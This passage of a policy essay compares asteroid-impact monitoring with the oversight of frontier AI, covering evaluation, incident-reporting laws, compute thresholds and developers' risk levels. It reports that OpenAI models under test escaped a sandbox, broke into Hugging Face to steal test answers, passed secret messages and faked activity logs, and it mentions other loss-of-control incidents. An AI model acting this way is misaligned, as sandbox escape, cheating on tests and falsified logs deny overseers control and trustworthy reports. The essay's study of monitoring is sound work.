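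The comparison also breaks down because a well-measured orbit is useful for decades, while a measurement of AI capability can be out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of unfamiliar environments that people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In September OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In November ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Plans for the autumn based on the March result would have been badly wrong, and even in November the score depended heavily on the software around the model.

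An asteroid's size is also a single quantity, whereas a model's ability varies from subject to subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on an index that combines many tests. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A monitor interested mainly in cyberattacks would rank the two models differently from one interested in mathematics.

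### What AI monitors could copy

Several habits of asteroid astronomers don't require a known population or measurements that last for decades. One is having different people repeat the same calculation. The three impact-monitoring centres use different software and compare their answers, which helps them find mistakes. Having three centres also lets the work continue if one fails, as nearly happened in January 2025, when wildfires forced NASA's centre to evacuate and its servers shut down.

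AI evaluation already has some of this. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so Fithian and ErnestScribbler could recalculate the horizons. But they used METR's own runs, so any fault in how METR had set up a model would have carried over into their results. A full check would require another organisation to run the model again, preferably with its own tasks and elicitation. METR (2026) has shown that repeat measurement can work, at least within one organisation. It retested 14 models on a larger set of tasks, using Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier ranges.

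Stating the uncertainty takes even less work. *NEOMOD 2* (2023), an update of the population model, gives a range as well as a best figure for completeness. Orbit analysts give less weight to observations that arrive without error estimates, even if the observations may be good. About a fifth of the data on 2024 YR4 came in an old format that had no field for error estimates. A government testing office could likewise give little weight to any score that lacked a range or a description of the scaffold. The two November scores on ARC-AGI-3 show why the description matters as much as the range.

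A shared archive would be harder to copy. Astronomers send the asteroid positions they measure to the Minor Planet Center, where anyone can use them. But publishing an AI test can make its later results unreliable, and some results are dangerous or commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An AI archive would probably need a public part for scores and methods, and a closed part where approved testers could see the tasks and full records of the runs.

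It would also have to include the models themselves. Astronomers can use old photographs of the sky to answer new questions, but METR could retest only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Developers could keep retired models available to testers at modest cost. Testers could then apply new elicitation methods to an old model and see how much the original evaluation had missed.

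Routine follow-up may be the most useful practice to copy, because it does not depend on anyone recognising the danger at the start. Observers on three continents had measured 2024 YR4 before any of them knew it might hit Earth. METR has limited staff and does not promise to test every important model. When it updated its public list in May 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A testing office with enough money could examine every leading model at release and again every few months, as users found better tools for it, whether or not the first result was alarming.

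## Open skies and private laboratories

A testing office can examine every leading AI model only if the developers give it access. Astronomers need no one's permission to observe asteroids, so planetary defense developed without laws on access. People who monitor AI have to rely on developers' invitations, legal duties, employees who speak up, models that anyone can download, and what they can infer from chips and power lines.

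### Why astronomers share what they see

At least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4. According to Borzych, 24 of the observatories supplied the most useful data on its position. Small telescopes first confirmed the asteroid, but as it moved away and faded, observers needed telescopes with mirrors more than 8 metres wide and then the James Webb Space Telescope, which helped them estimate its size at about 60 metres. Nobody had to decide in advance which of these observers should have access to the asteroid.

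If one observatory declines to look at an asteroid, or keeps quiet about it, another can observe the same patch of sky, although telescopes have owners and time on the largest is scarce. Astronomers also gain by reporting quickly, since the discoverer gets the credit and may propose a name. Once a report is public, others can keep tracking the asteroid without the discoverer. The team at ATLAS, the survey that found 2024 YR4, heard about the raised risk only in mid-January, when other people had already been tracking the asteroid for weeks.

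An AI developer that finds something alarming in its own model has much less reason to report it than an astronomer who finds a threatening asteroid. The news might scare customers, help competitors or bring a lawsuit, and usually nobody else can find the same thing.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the clearest example so far, an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging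 Face, which announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. If the models had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, no outsider could have noticed.

### Testing by invitation

After the attack, OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report contained details that outsiders could not have found on their own. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the AI agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

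OpenAI's terms allowed the investigators to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. So although the report is good evidence about what the models did, it provides almost none about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

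This is the usual weakness of voluntary access. A developer can invite capable testers and answer their questions honestly, but still keep them away from the most embarrassing subject. It can also decline to invite them next time. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

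### What the law requires in late 2026

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the audits. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that takes effect in 2027. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
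| Models | Presumed to pose a "systemic risk" above 10^25 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations | Above 10^26 training operations |
| Developers with the most duties | Any that put such a model on the EU market | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must report | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of vital infrastructure | "Critical safety incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" |
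| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new state office, DIGIT |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

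Both American laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Smaller companies above the computing threshold have lighter duties. In California they must publish a high-level transparency report, according to a legislative analysis on the site of California Compute (2025), and report incidents, as large developers must. New York requires large developers to register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's legislature originally voted for fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, but amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

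The European rules give officials the most power. The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model itself. The Act's deadline for reporting incidents is vague, but a voluntary code of practice gives developers between two and 15 days, depending on the type of incident. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly targeted other parts of the Act, such as its rules for high-risk uses.

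The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of California's law. At a hearing in August, a Cal OES official said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena explain how the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois share, could exclude such an attack. Three of its four categories apply only if someone has been hurt or there has been comparable damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

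The attack might have met some of those conditions, but a developer would need to investigate to know whether it met all of them. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to start the investigation. New York's shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, since an incident that doesn't qualify has no reporting deadline. A similar rule for asteroids would require astronomers to report only those that had already caused damage.

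SB 53 also imposes a duty that does not depend on harm. According to the Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which quotes the law, large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose. This is the closest thing in American law to routine observation of unreleased models, although the developer decides how to do the assessment.

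Prosecutors have had to use older laws as well. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under public nuisance law and a general ban on unfair business practices, which carries penalties of $2,500 per violation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public.

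If those figures are right, outsiders knew about at most a third of the incidents. Even the 80 include only incidents that the company noticed and chose to acknowledge. No court has tested the claim yet. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

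Developers may also break the promises in their own frameworks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An outsider could spot this only because OpenAI had published the commitment, and watchdogs can check such commitments even when they can't see the model.

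### What Congress might replace

Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Yam News. Several proposals would override, or preempt, state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) outlines a bill that Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

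The House draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Its reporting rule is better than the states'. Under the definition that Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published, a developer would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, even if no one was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers would have 72 hours to report and that the bill would create a public register of large developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

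Preemption could therefore improve or damage monitoring, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws and whether anyone enforces it. A federal office would be better placed to handle national security questions, but the main federal testing centre is small and has stopped publishing. Avoiding duplicate paperwork does not require cancelling state laws, since SB 53 already allows Cal OES to accept federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, as its text on CounselStack shows.

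### Employees and open models

Employees can reveal problems that invited testers and regulators don't know to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments narrowed the protected group to people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem during other work has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, and much of the AI-related conduct that worries people is legal.

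The FRONTIER Act would be even weaker in this respect. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Even with good protection, employees are an unreliable source of routine measurements, because they come forward when something has upset them and may see only one team's work. They are most useful for checking whether a company's official reports have left something out.

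Open-weight models are much more like asteroids, because outsiders can study them without asking permission. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, anyone with enough computers can run it. Testers can remove its safeguards to see what it can do without them, and they can test it again years later. Withdrawn models limited METR's retests, but a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

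That is also the danger of open weights, because criminals can remove the safeguards too and no regulator can recall the model. The main limitation for a monitor is that developers usually keep their most capable models to themselves. One of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so testing open models would not have revealed what it could do. Such tests can at least establish what everybody can now do. If open models lag the best closed ones by a fairly steady interval, the tests also indicate what the closed ones could do earlier.

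### Counting chips and operations

Computing power is the part of AI that outsiders can most easily track, much as astronomers track asteroids. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which come from very few manufacturers, fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town. Outsiders can estimate much of this from sales records, satellite photographs and grid connections without seeing the model.

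This is one reason that laws use computing power to decide which models to cover. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

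6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

Someone who knows neither number can work from the hardware instead:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and training runs at 40% of that speed. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach a total of 10^26 in about 29 days. With cooling and other equipment, they might draw 150 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide from the company that supplies the power.

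An outsider can calculate the most training that a site could do in a month. But the chips could have spent that month answering customers' questions, which looks the same from outside. A developer can also split a training run between several sites or rent chips in another country. To find out what the chips were doing, an inspector would need the operator's records or a device on the chips that keeps a trustworthy log.

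The thresholds also get weaker with time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If that pace held, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, far below the American threshold, and using less than the European threshold eight months after that. The estimate is uncertain, but a fixed threshold will eventually miss models that would have alarmed the legislators who chose it. A lower threshold would cover those models, but also many harmless ones.

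Computing done after the initial training is another difficulty. Developers now improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. California counts this computing towards its threshold, but the simple formula leaves out the work of generating the attempts. None of the thresholds counts the computing used to run a finished model. A company can get better results by letting a model think for longer or by running many copies together, as happened with the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face.

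The revenue test also leaves a gap, because a well-funded laboratory that sells very little could train a model above 10^26 operations and still have only the lighter duties in California and New York. It would be safer to apply the full duties to any developer that exceeds a threshold for either revenue or total computing power. Computing power is best used to decide where to look first, but it can also help catch a developer that claims to have trained nothing large while its data centre has been drawing full power for months.

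### Should developers have to disclose more?

Companies object that disclosure could expose their trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised this objection to the audits and data-sharing in a federal AI bill that his group otherwise supports, according to an article on ArcaMax. Disclosure could also put the public at risk, because a detailed account of how a model broke out of a sandbox might help someone repeat it.

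New York and California already exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) criticises New York for this. California's exemption is in *SB 53*, which does let members of the public submit their own reports. Secrecy answers the companies' objection but gives up the main advantage of astronomy, which is that outsiders can find mistakes. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face attack, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies asked many of the best questions in public.

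States could publish the number of incidents at each company, with dates and rough categories, and keep the methods confidential. The count alone would reveal very little to a competitor, and in OpenAI's case it would have exposed the gap between 27 and 80 without a lawsuit. Officials could share the details among themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests doing this through a secure system that state financial regulators already use.

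The incentive not to look is harder to deal with. If a company must report every danger it discovers, the easiest way to comply is to discover fewer. SB 53 requires summaries of whatever risk assessments a developer makes of its internal use, so a developer that makes none, or only shallow ones, has less to send. Bonta's lawsuit may also discourage companies from looking. OpenAI tracked more than 80 incidents and acknowledged them to investigators, and that number is now evidence against it, while a company with worse records would have been harder to sue.

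Arnold and Llerena recommend that laws set minimum standards for the assessments, so that skipping one is a violation. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and submit most of them at regular intervals instead of in a rush before a launch. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites another model in its proposal for a voluntary AI incident hub, the confidential system through which American pilots report their own mistakes. That model would suit near misses but would work less well for serious incidents, because there are so few frontier developers that an anonymous report about a very advanced model would not stay anonymous for long.

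Minimum standards seem the best of these remedies. They work only if the state can tell a serious assessment from a token one, which takes expert staff and some access to the models. Otherwise, officials would mostly have to take companies at their word. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach of letting companies choose their methods and having government check their claims, but it concludes that the state needs to get better at evaluating models.

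Finally, most firms under these laws will never cause a catastrophe, but all of them will have to pay for lawyers and paperwork. Astronomers also spend nearly all their time on harmless objects, but their monitoring places no burden on what they observe. The existing duties are light, though, and the largest companies can easily afford them. New York exempts accredited universities, as 張 notes. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

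Some developers have asked for more regulation. In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to follow, so its support does not prove that the burden is reasonable. The objection about burden is stronger against compulsory audits and long tests before release, which could delay a product by weeks, than against a requirement to send a short notice when a model escapes from its sandbox.

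## Turning measurements into levels of alarm

On 11 March 1998 the Minor Planet Center told asteroid astronomers that 1997 XF11, an asteroid nearly 1 km wide, might hit Earth in 2028. The astronomers had the data but no agreed way to judge how alarming it was, or to explain that to anyone else. They now have two scales for this, one for the public and one for specialists. AI developers have written their own alarm levels, but these rarely include a number, and the companies can change them.

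### The false alarm of 1998

The Center meant its message only for people who could make more observations, but the news spread and journalists played up the prospect of disaster. Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, two orbit specialists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), then analysed the orbit more thoroughly and found that an impact in 2028 was "essentially impossible". According to JPL's *Twenty years of planetary defense* (2018), they used observations that astronomers already had, so the alarm came from announcing a result before finishing the analysis. Photographs from 1990 soon confirmed that the asteroid would pass at more than twice the Moon's distance.

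Chodas concluded that results like this need peer review before anyone announces them. In 1999 the International Astronomical Union, the astronomers' professional body, offered to check any predicted impact within 72 hours. The laboratory now lists the possible impacts it finds in a public table. Keeping them secret would have made the next leak look like a cover-up. Further observations remove most objects from the table, so an asteroid's appearance there is seldom news.

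### The Torino scale and Apophis

The Torino scale gives the public a whole number from 0 to 10 for each object, based on its chance of hitting Earth and the energy an impact would release. Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist, proposed an early version in 1995, and astronomers adopted the scale at a 1999 conference in Turin (Torino in Italian).

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
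| 1 | Green | A routine discovery that is very unlikely to hit |
| 2–4 | Yellow | Astronomers should pay attention; at levels 3 and 4 the chance of a damaging impact is at least 1% |
| 5–7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global damage |
| 8–10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global damage |

The highest level so far is 4, which the asteroid Apophis reached in December 2004. Astronomers had calculated that Apophis, which is more than 300 metres across, might hit Earth on 13 April 2029. The probability climbed to 2.7% on 27 December, but the same day astronomers found the asteroid in images from the previous March, which ruled out the 2029 impact. Later radar observations ruled out any impact for at least a century. The alarm got little press coverage because the Indian Ocean tsunami had struck on 26 December.

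In 2005 astronomers rewrote the descriptions of the lower levels. The yellow levels, which had covered events "meriting concern", now cover events "meriting attention by astronomers". The change was sensible because most objects at those levels will turn out to be harmless, and the public can do nothing useful about them in the meantime.

### The Palermo scale

The Torino scale takes very little account of time, so a possible impact next year can have the same level as one in ninety years. Specialists deciding which asteroid to observe first use the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the ordinary risk from everything else:

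PS = log10[P ÷ (f × T)]

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the asteroid's impact probability and T is the number of years until the possible impact. E is the energy of that impact in megatons, and f is the background rate, the average number of impacts per year with at least that much energy.

The worst estimate for 2024 YR4 was close to a 3.1% chance of an impact in 7.8 years with an energy of 8 megatons. The background rate f for impacts of at least that energy is about 0.0057 a year, or one every 176 years. Multiplying f by 7.8 years gives 0.044, the number of such impacts expected in that time. Dividing 0.031 by 0.044 gives 0.70, and the logarithm of 0.70 is about −0.15.

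This means that the asteroid's chance of hitting was about 70% of the background risk, which is the chance that some other object at least as powerful would hit before then. A score of 0 would mean that the two risks were equal, and each additional point multiplies the ratio by ten. Specialists consider a score between −2 and 0 worth careful monitoring and a positive score worth some concern. Apophis peaked at about 1.1, or roughly 13 times the background risk.

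The formula needs a background rate, which astronomers estimate from counts of craters and asteroids. For a 15-megaton explosion, about the size of Tunguska, the formula gives one impact every 290 years, close to the 300 years the Spaceguard report assumed in 1992. The rate is still uncertain for small objects. If the true rate at 8 megatons were a third of what the formula gives, the score in the example would rise from −0.15 to about 0.3, and the same asteroid would move from "monitor" to "some concern".

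### Proposals for an AI scale

Nobody has a background rate for AI catastrophes. An analyst could substitute an expert's guess, but estimates from forecasting tournaments differ by a factor of 35, enough to move a Palermo score by 1.5 points. The impact probability would also have to be a judgement, so the score would compare two guesses.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, try to get around this problem. Their scale has six colours, from white to purple. The colour depends on the probability of a disaster over the next hundred years where scientists know it, and otherwise on how much preventive action the risk requires. They rate asteroids green, natural pandemics yellow, full-scale nuclear war orange and AI red. They argue that the method works because, for many of the worst risks, the right precautions would be much the same across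 a wide range of probabilities.

That is plausible for cheap precautions such as monitoring, but less so for expensive ones such as a halt to AI development. The method is also somewhat circular. People usually want an alarm level to help them decide what to do, but with this method experts have to decide what to do before they can choose the level.

The physicist Tommaso Dorigo stays closer to the original Torino scale in a Science 2.0 article that proposes a version for AI. He sorts threats into five bands of likelihood and three of severity, then combines these into an index from 0 to 10. A threat to human existence scores 10 if its probability is above 1 in 10,000, and 9 if it is lower. Superintelligent AI with goals that conflict with humanity's therefore scores at least 9, however unlikely it is.

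This takes away one of the Torino scale's most useful features, which is that levels can fall. Apophis went from 4 to 0 as astronomers learned more about it, and an asteroid reaches 10 only when a globally catastrophic collision is certain. On Dorigo's scale no discovery could bring superintelligence below 9, so people would soon learn to ignore the number. Dorigo calls the likelihoods "totally arbitrary", thinks nobody should use them to allocate money, and offers the scale mainly to start an argument about which threats matter most.

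*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford, takes a more practical approach. It recommends sorting individual AI systems, rather than AI as a whole, into tiers with precautions known in advance. Where possible, the tiers should depend on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Caputo, Campos and colleagues think cyberattacks suit this method because organisations already report attacks, and because AI will probably break into weak systems before strong ones, so small harms should provide some evidence before large ones happen.

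For risks that nobody can quantify, such as loss of control, the memo suggests describing a few disasters in detail and basing the tiers on how much of each has already come true. It would base the tiers on capabilities alone only if that fails. Caputo and colleagues also want a safety margin, so that a system near a boundary goes into the higher tier. The margin would be wider where measurements are poor or the possible harm is worse. The Palermo formula used by astronomers has no such margin, but astronomers can usually get a better measurement within days.

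### What triggers a developer's levels

Frontier developers mostly base their thresholds on capabilities, which the memo treats as a last resort. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what the company thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
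|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses and advise policymakers on warning signs | Make the same case for well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
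| A model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Publish its assessment of the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong case that models will not do this |
| AI can replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Log all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research and get outside review | Make a strong case that covers hostile states and the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

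Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "significantly" and "plausible", so someone has to interpret them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve it.

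The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025 worked in a similar way. OpenAI rated models "High" if they could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if they could open up new routes. High models needed safeguards before release, and Critical models also needed them during development. An internal group advised the company's leaders, who made the decisions. Google DeepMind tested for "critical capability levels" and set a lower alert level for each, so that staff would have time to prepare before a model reached the critical level. This early warning is similar to the safety margin Caputo and colleagues recommend.

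An asteroid's Torino level doesn't oblige anybody to act. The companies' levels are more ambitious because they combine an alarm with a promised response, so a company that finds the response too expensive has a reason to raise the alarm less often.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

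One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Another reason was that governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. A third was that one company might not be able to put in place the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". It could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

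Competition was the other reason. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI had already reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

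Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Critics also asked why any other company would make such a promise if Anthropic, which had presented itself as the careful one, could not keep it.

Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it still holds when it is hard to keep. Its argument about ambiguous test results is better, since a rule that depends on a clear result cannot work if the tests never produce one. But ambiguity is a reason to add a safety margin, as Anthropic says it did by applying safeguards before it was sure they were necessary. Ambiguity doesn't explain why the company should be free to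 continue if it knows that a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic still promises that if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Outsiders will find this promise hard to enforce because Anthropic itself judges how close its competitors are.

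### The threshold Anthropic met in November

The most important test of the new policy so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if two years' normal progress happens in one and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and how efficiently they use it each year, that is a ninefold improvement. Two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

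Of Anthropic's thresholds, this one comes closest to the Palermo scale, because it compares a measurement with a background rate. But that rate is how fast AI would have improved without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic has to estimate it from earlier progress and then separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and chips.

In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Even so, most of the researchers involved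 at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR's broader study of the company estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the same study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not work on the study or see the unredacted evidence.

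On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Acting on a forecast is sensible, since by the time test scores show that research has sped up, the research has already happened. But the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study included its forecasts for future models, as Zinner notes, so readers cannot check how the company reached this level of alarm.

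The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future ones. Amodei described the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard of safety and said that no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI had delayed training in September after one of its models got around security controls and gained access to the internet. Because one delay followed an incident and the other was an executive's choice, neither shows that a preset level can stop a company.

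In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing AI altogether is neither possible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down. He now wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Such a law would do what Anthropic's own promise no longer does, and it is consistent with the company's argument about competition because it would bind rivals too.

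### Can a scale work without probabilities?

Hurricane forecasters rate storms from 1 to 5 by wind speed alone, with no estimate of probability. People trust the scale because anyone with the right instruments can measure wind and because past storms have shown how much damage each category does to houses. An AI scale could likewise rank models by what they can do. It would need tests that give similar results when different people run them, and some evidence of how much harm each level of ability leads to. Cyberattacks may soon provide that evidence, but for AI-designed pathogens it would come from outbreaks that everyone hopes never happen.

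Nuclear regulation offers another way to manage without a single number. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 per year. Britain relies much less on fixed limits. Its operators must show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth, and an independent regulator judges each plant separately. In both countries, the government decides what risk is acceptable and the operator has to prove that it meets that standard. Behrens and Özcan found that AI companies mostly decide what risk is acceptable themselves, as well as making the case that they meet their own standard.

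The British system suggests that an independent judge matters more than a precise probability. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. It would rank most systems by how many of three qualities they are strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. National authorities would have to approve the riskier ones. People would argue about whether a model was "strong" in autonomy, but its developer would not make the final decision.

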